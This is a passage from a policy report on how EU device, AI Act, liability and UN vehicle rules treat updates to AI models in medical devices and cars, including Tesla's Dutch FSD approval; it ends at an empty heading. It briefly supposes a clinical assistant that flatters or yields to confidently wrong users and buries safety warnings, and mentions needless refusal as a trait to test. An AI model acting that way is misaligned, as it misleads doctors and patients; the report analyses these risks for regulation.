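| Further assessment, if needed | 90 days | begins its audit or its examination of the documentation | approves the change |
| Supplement to the certificate, if needed | 20 days | has announced its approval (the count starts the next day) | issues the supplement and enters it in Eudamed, the EU's device database |

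The three stages add up to 140 days, but a review can take much longer. The notified body may stop the clock up to five times during the first two stages while it waits for the maker to answer questions or correct faults, and once more in the last stage while the maker checks the certificate. The two agree on the length of each pause, and the regulation sets no upper limit. The clock also stops while the notified body waits for an opinion from a regulator or an expert panel. The 90 days begin only when the notified body starts work, and the regulation sets no deadline for starting on a change.

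Suppose a maker submits a complete file on 1 March 2027 and the notified body uses all the time it has. The maker would get its supplement by about 19 July if there were no pauses, or by about 1 November if there were five pauses of three weeks each.

Even the 140 days are a third of the fourteen months for which the pinned version of Claude was available. A maker would also need time beforehand to test the new model and write the documentation. It could easily spend half of the time a model is available getting it approved, and would soon have to start again with the next one. If the notified body decides that the device needs a full new assessment, the limits add up to 170 days, not counting pauses and assuming that it audits the quality system and examines the product at the same time.

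A missed deadline doesn't count as approval, and the notified body may not refuse a change merely because time has run out. The main pressure on slow notified bodies will be publicity, because from 2028 they must publish annual reports on how long their assessments took and what they cost, including assessments of changes.

The regulation also gives notified bodies a way to find changes that makers did not report. Certificates currently last at most five years. To renew an individual device's certificate that expires on or after 25 November 2027, a maker will have to list all changes since the last certification, "notified or not". A maker that had replaced the model and judged the swap too minor to report would then have to disclose it, possibly years later. The regulation does not require this list for renewing a quality system certificate, the kind that most class IIa and IIb software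 has.

### Change control plans in Europe

The MDR has no equivalent of the US predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board have tried to make some allowance for planned changes in joint guidance, which Hogan Lovells describes. Under the AI Act, certain changes that a company planned at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The guidance recommends that notified bodies not treat them as changes under Section 4.10 either.

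Hogan Lovells welcomes this reading but doubts that every notified body will adopt it. The guidance isn't binding, and Section 4.10 itself contains no exemption. A notified body that let a planned change go ahead without review could later be accused of neglecting its legal duty, and European Court of Justice rulings have increased its liability risk. The EU also hasn't explained what a manufacturer must document in advance. Hogan Lovells expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's function largely the same, so it would be a poor fit for a supplier's new model.

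The European Commission's December 2025 reform proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would write predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into the MDR itself. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that a maker need not report, changes that it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the maker would also agree on a PCCP, and the maker could then make changes that follow the plan "without prior information", that is, without telling the notified body first.

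At a conference in early 2026, Nada Alkhayat of the Commission explained that the plans were meant to make software changes easier, including future changes to AI, and that the AI Act had been an inspiration. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports her remarks. The proposed provision is much shorter than the American rules:

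| | US plan | Proposed EU plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In law since December 2022 | Proposal |
| Who agrees to it | The FDA | The device's notified body |
| When | With an application for the device | "Where appropriate" |
| Contents | FDA guidance recommends a list of changes, test methods with pass marks, and an assessment of their impact | Not specified |
| Limits | No change of intended use | None stated in the provision |
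| Public information | FDA guidance recommends a summary of the plan | None required by the provision |

The EU could fill in these details through guidance. Until then, each of the 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR could decide for itself what makes a good plan. One might not let a plan cover any change of foundation model, while another might accept a newer version from the same supplier if it passed an agreed set of tests. The arguments for and against such a plan are the same in the United States, but a single agency decides there and can apply what it learns from one device to the next.

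Makers might also have to wait for the benefits. Baker McKenzie points out that the amendment changes the requirements for notified bodies, which would first have to update their procedures and contracts. The firm suggests that makers could ask for more relaxed terms once the law is in force.

Other parts of the reform would give notified bodies fewer chances to notice a changed model. They would audit makers every two years instead of every year, provided there were no safety concerns. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and periodic reviews would replace recertification. New classification rules would also move some software into lower risk classes. With audits two years apart, a maker with a PCCP could adopt a new model, use it until the supplier retired it, and replace it again before the notified body examined either swap. That may be acceptable for a device with a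 narrow task and strict tests. For an assistant that advises doctors on treatment, the plan should at least require the maker to report each swap and its test results promptly, even if the maker need not wait for approval.

### Where the reform stands

EU health ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament has not yet adopted its position, but its public health committee has approved the revisions and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December, which may have meant the committee's. Parliament was expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council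 of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, so the provision on change control plans could still change or disappear.

According to the June report, member states broadly supported the reform, but several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Several also supported the plan to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and some wanted additional powers to set AI requirements within medical device law.

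Industry groups want fewer reviews. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, strongly supports certificates without an expiry date and a clearer distinction between changes that need approval and those that don't. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomes improvements in the Council's position but criticises it for keeping a duty to recertify. This duty has some value for devices with a foundation model because it guarantees that someone outside the company will eventually look at the accumulated changes.

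The notified bodies want more uniform practice and are wary of losing safeguards. About 50 of their experts contributed to Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), which proposes a central office to coordinate procedures and provide common templates. If that office also produced a template for change control plans, it could prevent some differences between notified bodies, although it would not decide on individual devices.

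TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks and weakening safety requirements for AI. Some of its members are notified bodies, so they have a financial interest in keeping those checks. The association suggests reducing checks and costs only for makers with a proven record of quality and safety, and Team-NB also wants to reward good compliance. This makes sense for a manufacturer that has produced the same pump reliably for ten years. After a model swap, a good record still shows that the maker tests carefully, but it was earned with a different model and is little evidence of how the new one will respond to a doctor who is confidently wrong.

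## What do the EU's AI and product liability laws ask of each company?

The EU AI Act places most duties on the product maker. The maker needs a new assessment after an unplanned change that affects compliance, probably even if the model supplier made the change. The supplier must document its model and help the maker comply, but no article expressly requires it to announce an update. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured patient can claim compensation from the maker and sometimes from the supplier. The AI Act's rules for high-risk products don't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

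### When a change needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. For a medical device, that is normally the product maker. Device software is high-risk under the Act if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for nearly all device software in class IIa or above. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

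Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

Replacing the model rarely changes a product's stated purpose, so the usual question is whether it affects compliance. The Act sets no threshold for this. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests looking for new functions that bring new risks, and for significant effects on performance or on qualities such as bias and robustness. It suggests doing this for revised system prompts and replaced filters as well as new models. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still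 preparing its own guidelines.

The Act can be read in two ways on whether replacing a device's model requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) refers to a change by which compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to one that "may affect" it. Under the first wording, a maker could swap the model, run its tests, find the device still compliant and conclude that it needs no new assessment. Under the second, the swap itself would require one, because nobody can rule out an effect in advance. The recital gives a change of "software architecture" as an example, and replacing the model that does the clinical work is at least as big a change. Recitals aren't binding, but a cautious maker would follow this one, because otherwise the maker alone would judge the tests that a notified body is supposed to check.

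The high-risk requirements don't mention flattery or deception. The assistant that left its dabigatran warning until the last line might keep its accuracy score, but that placement makes the danger harder for a doctor to notice, which is a matter of human oversight. The placement is also a matter of risk management if the maker's risk file covers misleading emphasis. If the file doesn't, the maker could miss the problem, as it could under the FDA's test.

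CERRE notes that, under the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect. This saves a lot of work when a manufacturer replaces a battery, but less when it replaces a language model, because the new model could answer any question differently.

### Does the exemption for planned changes cover a new model?

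Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment are not a substantial modification. Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which would describe a speech recogniser that gradually adjusts to its user's accent. The exemption probably doesn't cover a supplier training a new model and switching its customers over to it, because that wouldn't fit the recital's description.

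A maker could instead rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned at the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also has an entry for predetermined changes that isn't limited to learning systems.

The broader reading need not make the exemption for learning systems superfluous, because lawmakers may have added it to remove doubt about systems that change without anyone deciding on each change. The broader reading also avoids an odd result, in which a device could retrain itself in use without a new assessment but a maker that tested every planned version before release would still need one.

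Even so, the maker must have planned the change in some detail. A note in the file that "the supplier may replace the model from time to time" is not enough, because it contains no assessment of the effects. CERRE says that later changes to a system must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. A maker would have a reasonable claim to the exemption if it had a detailed plan of the kind the FDA recommends, for a model with a narrow task, and kept the old version in use until the new one had passed its tests. It would not have such a claim if the supplier updated the model without notice, because patients would be using the new model before anyone had run the tests.

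CERRE discusses a similar case, in which the vendor of a recruitment tool moves it to a newer general-purpose model and its accuracy changes significantly. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, since that depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule. CERRE states that its research is independent.

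Another of CERRE's examples shows that a planned change to one product can cause trouble in a different one. A hospital uses one company's AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another company's to watch for deterioration on the ward. The second system sets tighter alarm limits for patients whom the first has rated high-risk. The first company then recalibrates its model under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

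Suppose 100 elderly patients a month move from the high-risk group to the low-risk group as a result. The ward system gives them looser alarm limits, which its maker chose for patients the old model rated as low-risk. Some alarms may now come too late. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and CERRE finds it unclear who is responsible for the combination.

### Which company becomes the provider?

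Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, operator or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a diagnostic tool becomes the provider of that tool.

Operators can become providers too. For example, a hospital might run a certified device through its own cloud account, and its IT department might switch the device to a cheaper model. If this is a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. The original maker is no longer the provider of that system, though it may have to help the hospital comply.

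Read literally, the same rule could apply to a model supplier, which is a "third party" whose update might substantially modify a medical device already on the market. The supplier would then become the provider of a device it may not know exists, and the device maker would be released from its duties under the Act.

That can't be the intended result. Article 25 deals separately with companies that supply models and other components, and requires them to help the provider comply, which makes sense only if the device maker remains the provider. The maker also chose to build on a model that someone else could alter. The better reading is that the maker must treat the supplier's update as a change to its own device, but no guidance confirms this, and CERRE doesn't discuss the case.

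### What the model supplier must tell the product maker

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the duty extends to anyone whose tools, services or components go into the system.

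The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthened these rules. Article 25(4) now names AI models, and companies that breach it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The Omnibus also specifies the help that an original provider owes a company that takes over as provider, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

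CERRE notes that Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, so a supplier whose terms prohibit medical use might still owe help to a device maker that built on its model anyway. The exemption for free and open-source components also doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for, broadly, foundation models. Read literally, the Act would require Alibaba to have a written agreement with every device maker that downloads Qwen for a high-risk product. It is unclear whether a standard licence would be enough.

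The rules are weakest on notice of a model swap. Article 25(4) doesn't expressly require the agreement to include advance warning of updates, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. A maker can argue that it can't comply without such warning because it wouldn't know when to test again. This is a good argument for putting a notice period in the contract, but it doesn't replace one.

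A separate set of duties already applies to suppliers of general-purpose models, whatever products their customers build. Under Article 53, they must keep documentation of the model up to date and make information available to companies that want to build on it. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
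- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software

A maker would learn from these items that a new version exists and whether the interface still works, but not whether the new model gives in more easily to a patient who insists. Article 53 requires suppliers to document their evaluation results, but in a file that goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Suppliers must also give makers enough information for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a maker could ask for results on flattery or needless refusal. A supplier could answer that the results are trade secrets, which the article protects.

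The Commission's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* similarly commits companies that sign it to keep their documentation current and provide relevant information to companies building on the model. But even current documentation on a website is useful only to product makers that check it. It may also omit changes to filters or default settings, because those belong to the service around the model.

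Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and reducing systemic risks; handling and reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model against cyberattack. Some of this work concerns alignment-relevant behaviour, since the code of practice includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks to examine. But this work focuses on large-scale harm, so a model could pass every such test and still give in to a confident patient.

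### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

A product maker that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become a model supplier itself, with duties under Article 53. The Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 on when this happens. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

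A rough calculation shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from this threshold. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number set in training) and each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a supplier trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A device maker then fine-tunes the whole model on 50,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens:

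6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning uses 0.001% of the original computing power, and the threshold is about 33,000 times that amount. The maker would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, or 5 billion discharge letters used once each. The maker may not know the original figure for a closed model. In that case, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk.

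Almost no device maker will exceed this threshold, which is reasonable if the aim is to spare small companies from documenting models they didn't build. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes.

The threshold also does not affect whether the device needs a new assessment. A maker that fine-tunes the model in a device already on sale still has to consider whether the change is a substantial modification, even if the fine-tuning used a hundred-thousandth of the original computing power.

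### Medical devices, machinery and vehicles

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the high-risk rules. The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of its ordinary assessment under device law, so the maker won't need a second assessor.

The overlap between the two laws may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce the duties in Article 25, but not the rule in Article 43 that a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

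The Act applies to devices already on the market before August 2028 only once their design changes significantly, which its preamble treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Until then, the maker can keep producing new units of the same model without the Act applying to them. Devices intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include some products for public hospitals.

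The grace period gives makers a reason to avoid changing the model. Suppose two similar devices go on sale in June 2028. One uses a model on a supplier's servers, which the supplier retires in August 2029. The maker then has to replace the model, and if that is a significant change, the device must immediately meet the whole Act. The other maker runs open weights on its own servers and can keep selling the original design for years. Its device is predictable but might keep faults that newer models no longer have.

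The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products covered by the laws listed there. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements for AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission's December 2025 proposal for reforming device law would move medical devices to Section B as well, so device makers' obligations could still change before the high-risk rules apply to them.

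Vehicles have been in Section B from the start. The rules on substantial modification and written agreements with suppliers don't apply to high-risk AI systems in cars. When the Commission adopts new type approval rules on AI safety components, it only has to consider the Act's technical requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight. These don't include Article 43, so the AI Act doesn't bring its test for modified systems into vehicle law. Roadside systems are treated differently. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a standalone high-risk system, which must comply from 2 December 2027.

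Article 53's duties apply to a model's supplier whatever product the model goes into. A supplier whose language model powers a car's voice assistant must therefore give documentation to the company that builds the assistant.

### Who pays if an update harms someone?

The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, which the AI Act does not. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

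The Directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the device or on a distant server. If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. Components can be intangible, so a foundation model that a device reaches through an interface should count as one. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a court might have to decide whether that exclusion covers open weights from a large technology company.

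A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from a software update or substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer didn't provide an update needed for safety. An update from another company counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it.

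Suppose the medication assistant goes on sale in 2027. The supplier then updates the model, the assistant starts accepting daily methotrexate reminders, and a patient is seriously injured.

The device maker is probably liable. If it requested the model by an alias, it accepted that the supplier decides when the model changes, which weakens any argument that it never agreed to this particular update. That argument is stronger if the supplier changed a pinned version it had promised to leave alone. Even then, the maker could send out its own updates, which the Directive also counts as control, and it could have built in a separate block on daily methotrexate.

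The supplier's liability is harder to predict, because the patient would have to show that the model itself was defective. A general-purpose model that agrees too readily may be a nuisance in most uses and dangerous in only a few. The supplier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect was due to the device's design. That defence would be strong if the supplier's terms excluded medical use and the device maker relied on the model as the only safeguard. It would be weak if the supplier had marketed the model to device makers or had broken a promise not to change it.

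No court has decided such a case under the new rules, so these outcomes are predictions:

| What happened | Product maker | Model supplier | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier updated the model behind an alias | Probably liable | Liable if the model itself was defective | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| The supplier altered a pinned version | Probably liable, but with a strong claim against the supplier | More likely to be liable | Not liable as a manufacturer |
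| The maker swapped the model and tested it poorly | Liable | Probably not, if the fault lay in the maker's design | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| The hospital connected a model that the maker had not approved | Probably not liable | Probably not | Possibly liable as the new manufacturer |
| The maker kept a model with a known dangerous fault | Probably liable for the missing update | Less likely if it had offered a corrected version | Not liable as a manufacturer |

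If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the patient. The companies can agree between themselves on who bears the cost, and a small device maker may have to accept a contract that makes it bear most of it. An operator can also be liable for negligence under national law, for example if a hospital ignored repeated warnings from its nurses.

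A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period within which an injured person can normally bring a claim. The Directive uses product safety law's definition of "substantial modification" where there is one, so whether a change counts as substantial under the AI Act could also determine whether it does under the Directive. A maker that swaps the model in a device first sold before December 2026 may bring that device under the new Directive.

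The rule on missing updates can conflict with the rules on prior assessment. Suppose a maker learns that its current model gives dangerous advice and that the supplier's new version doesn't. Switching at once may breach the assessment rules, but waiting several months for the notified body may make the maker liable to patients injured in the meantime. The safest course is usually to switch off the affected function or block the dangerous answers with a simple filter during the assessment, though the maker may have to assess the filter too.

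Patients would struggle to prove any of this without access to the companies' records. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and they must presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Both rules matter most when the supplier has retired the model. A maker that kept the conversation, the exact model version and its test results from before the update can at least show what it knew.

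## How do vehicle regulators treat an update to the driving model?

Under the United Nations vehicle rules, which the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply, the carmaker decides whether a software update affects anything its approval covers, and needs the approval authority's agreement only if it does. The authority audits how the carmaker makes these decisions, and further regulations on assisted and automated driving require tests and reports from the road. The United States does not approve vehicles before they are sold, so its regulator acts after a fault has appeared.

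A driving model is easier to supervise than a language model on a supplier's servers. It runs on a computer inside the car, because a car can't wait for a distant server before it brakes. Its weights change only when the car installs an update, and the carmaker controls updates even if another company built the model. For example, the British developer Wayve has agreed to supply driving software to Nissan, and new versions would reach drivers only through Nissan's updates.

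### How UN Regulation 156 works

Carmakers wanted to add functions such as driver assistance to cars they had already sold, as Zastrow (2021) explained in a presentation for the manufacturer Stellantis. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, lets them do so if the software still complies with the vehicle's type approval.

The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it controls and records updates. It submits documents and a signed declaration, and the authority checks that it has the necessary processes. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, describes this check as an audit that includes interviews, unlike conventional vehicle regulation. The regulation (UN, 2021) limits the certificate to three years and allows the authority to check again at any time. If the certificate expires,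 the maker's existing vehicle approvals remain valid. For each vehicle type, the authority or its test organisation also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the maker has done what its documents describe.

The maker then labels the software relevant to each approval with an identifier called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the steering software under Regulation 79 has one identifier and the driver assistance software under Regulation 171 has another. One identifier can cover programs on several of the car's computers. For each identifier, the maker keeps a register of the program versions and their "integrity validation data", typically a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. An inspector can use the register to check that a car contains the listed software.

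Before releasing an update, the maker identifies which vehicles are compatible with it and which other systems depend on the changed software. It also checks whether the update changes any characteristic that an approval depends on, or adds or enables a function that was missing or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to consider whether the approval documents need new entries, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the type approval.

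An update that raises the top speed for hands-free driving from 110 to 130 km/h changes an approved characteristic, so the maker has to apply to the authority. It applies under Regulation 171, which covers this function, not under Regulation 156. The authority can decide that the existing approval still holds, ask for more tests and extend the approval, or refuse. A new colour scheme for the map would not require an application. Unlike the FDA, which can authorise a list of future changes in a predetermined change control plan, the vehicle authority certifies the maker's method of judging changes as they arise.

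Most of the remaining rules concern safe installation. The maker must tell the user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If installing it while the car is moving could be dangerous, the car must not be drivable until the update has finished. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

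The maker also keeps a record of every update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems are type-approved, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. An authority that suspects a maker of treating a major change as a minor one can ask for this record, but Regulation 156 doesn't require the maker to submit it before each release.

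### Disputes over cars already on the road

Type approval was designed for vehicles leaving a factory, and it is hard to apply to vehicles that change years later. A maker might stop producing a car in 2027 and send a new driving model to the existing cars in 2029. By then, the successor type might have a different camera and need different software. It is unclear which approval the authority should extend, or whether it can extend one for a type no longer in production.

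The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on these rules, adopted the "01 series of amendments" to Regulation 156 in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' regulatory database (*UN R156*) records 42 votes in favour and none against. Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025).

Agreement on the text did not settle how to apply it. A 2026 interpretation paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses when it updates a registered vehicle, unless the maker plans no software updates under that regulation. Makers that don't store the identifiers in the car must currently declare their software versions to the authority, and do so again whenever a version changes. The paper proposes dropping this duty because makers will soon declare versions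 under each separate regulation anyway.

Governments are also deciding which regulations should include the identifiers. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add them to 13 regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking, driver assistance and automated lane keeping. A French draft in April had covered 15. The UN task force had left three of the regulations in square brackets to mark them as undecided, and had not settled how to treat components approved separately from the vehicle. The May proposal would also let a maker get separate approvals for the software in new and registered vehicles, and allow extensions for cars no longer in production. A formal version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), adds that authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

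Germany raised a different problem in March 2026. One authority had issued a maker's management system certificate and another had granted the type approval, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany wanted the same authority to issue the certificate and grant the approval. The UK replied that a management system covers a maker's whole organisation, and that requiring this would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. By May, both countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the authorities' duties. GlobalAutoRegs reports that several delegations had already opposed automatic recognition of each other's certificates at a UN meeting in September 2025.

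Germany's argument is especially strong for driving models. The authority that audits the management system sees how a maker decides that a retrained model is a minor change, while the authority that approves the driving function sees how the original model drove. If these are different authorities, neither is well placed to notice that the maker is classifying changes as minor too readily.

### Why a version number isn't enough for a neural network

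A hash shows that a model's weights have changed but not how the change affects the car's driving, since harmless and dangerous changes both produce a different hash. The RXSWIN is even less informative, because the maker has to change it only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that a retrained model doesn't need either, the new hash goes into the register but the RXSWIN stays the same.

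Suppose a maker retrains its model because drivers complain that it hesitates at roundabouts. The old model waited for a four-second gap in traffic, and the new one accepts three seconds. The maximum speed, driver warnings and list of functions stay the same, so the approval documents need no new entries. The new model also passes the approval tests, which cover lane keeping and braking for obstacles, even though it leaves one second less for cyclists, whom drivers often notice late.

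Whether the maker must go to the authority depends on what it means for old test results to "cover" the vehicle. On a strict reading, they don't cover a retrained model because they all came from the old weights, so every retrained model would have to go to the authority. On a looser reading, the results still apply as long as the characteristics they measured stay within the approved limits. This is more practical, but it leaves the change at roundabouts to the maker's judgement, because nobody measured gaps in the original tests.

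The choice matters more for a neural network than for older software. An engineer who edits a rule about roundabouts can usually name the situations it affects. Retraining adjusts many weights at once, so a change meant for roundabouts can also affect how the car merges onto a motorway. The resulting negative flips could occur in situations where the driver has learned to pay less attention.

### What the rules on assisted and automated driving add

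Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. It came into force in 2024 and requires much more than version control. The maker must show that the system keeps the driver engaged, and may not exaggerate the system's abilities when describing it. The authority audits the maker's safety analysis, and tests take place on tracks and public roads. After approval, the maker monitors safety-critical events and reports regularly to the authority.

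These reports are the part of the scheme most likely to reveal a change like the one at roundabouts, but only if someone breaks the results down by software version. If a maker releases a new model every month, an annual report could average the results of twelve models, and one bad model might go unnoticed.

In a system under Regulation 171, the driver is also a safeguard against the model's mistakes, but that safeguard is missing when the car drives itself and the person inside may look away. Regulation 157 has covered one such function, automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, since 2021. The UN has been preparing a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, along with a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China that belong to a different UN vehicle agreement. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 for a World Forum vote in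 June. If adopted then, the regulation couldn't take effect before about the start of 2027, because countries have six months to object.

The draft asks the maker for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit the maker's safety management, check the safety case, run tests on tracks and roads, and receive reports from vehicles in use. The safety case could be the most useful of these for a retrained model, though how much it helps the authority depends on how specific its original claims were. A maker that had argued its car was safe at roundabouts because it waited for four-second gaps would have to revise the argument if retraining shortened the gap to three. But if the maker had relied only on a low overall collision rate in simulation, the change might not affect the argument.

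### Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

The best-documented European case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can handle most driving tasks in towns and on motorways while the driver watches. Its model isn't strictly a foundation model, because Tesla trained it only to drive, but according to Electrek (2026), Tesla described it as trained on billions of kilometres of real driving. Tesla both develops the model and makes the car, so no outside developer can update the model without Tesla's knowledge.

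The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. Some of its features don't fit Regulation 171, so Tesla relied on Article 39 of the EU's type approval law, which lets an authority exempt new technology from a rule if the technology is at least as safe as the rule requires. Until the EU decides, such an approval is valid only in the country that grants it, though other member states may accept it. Electrek reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

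RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, totalling more than 3,000 hours, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test cars with recent Teslas that didn't have it. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics.

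Repeating this review for every new version would be impractical. Fitting 3,000 hours of tests into one month would keep more than four cars running day and night. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla pressed RDW to reduce the review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The emails, which Reuters obtained, suggest how a maker might react to a full review of each retrained model, though they don't prove that RDW gave way.

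RDW instead relies partly on monitoring, and temporarily requires reports monthly rather than yearly. In June 2026, it reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents".

That record is reassuring about frequent, serious faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so ordinary traffic would produce about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres. Assuming that no relevant incidents means no deaths, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 125 deaths per billion kilometres (3 ÷ 0.024), or 25 times the ordinary rate. An update that doubled the risk of a fatal crash could not be detected from these figures.

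The frequency of driver takeovers would be a much more sensitive measure. The Dutch cars covered the 24 million kilometres in about ten weeks, or roughly 350,000 a day. If drivers took over once every 500 kilometres with one version of the model and once every 250 kilometres with the next, takeovers would rise from about 700 a day to 1,400, and Tesla could see the difference within days. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) notes that RDW, in its latest statement, again reported no relevant incident that had required it to intervene, but didn't give the distance driven or the frequency of takeovers. RDW may receive such data in confidence, but without them outsiders can't tell whether an update improved the system.

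### How RDW handled a later change

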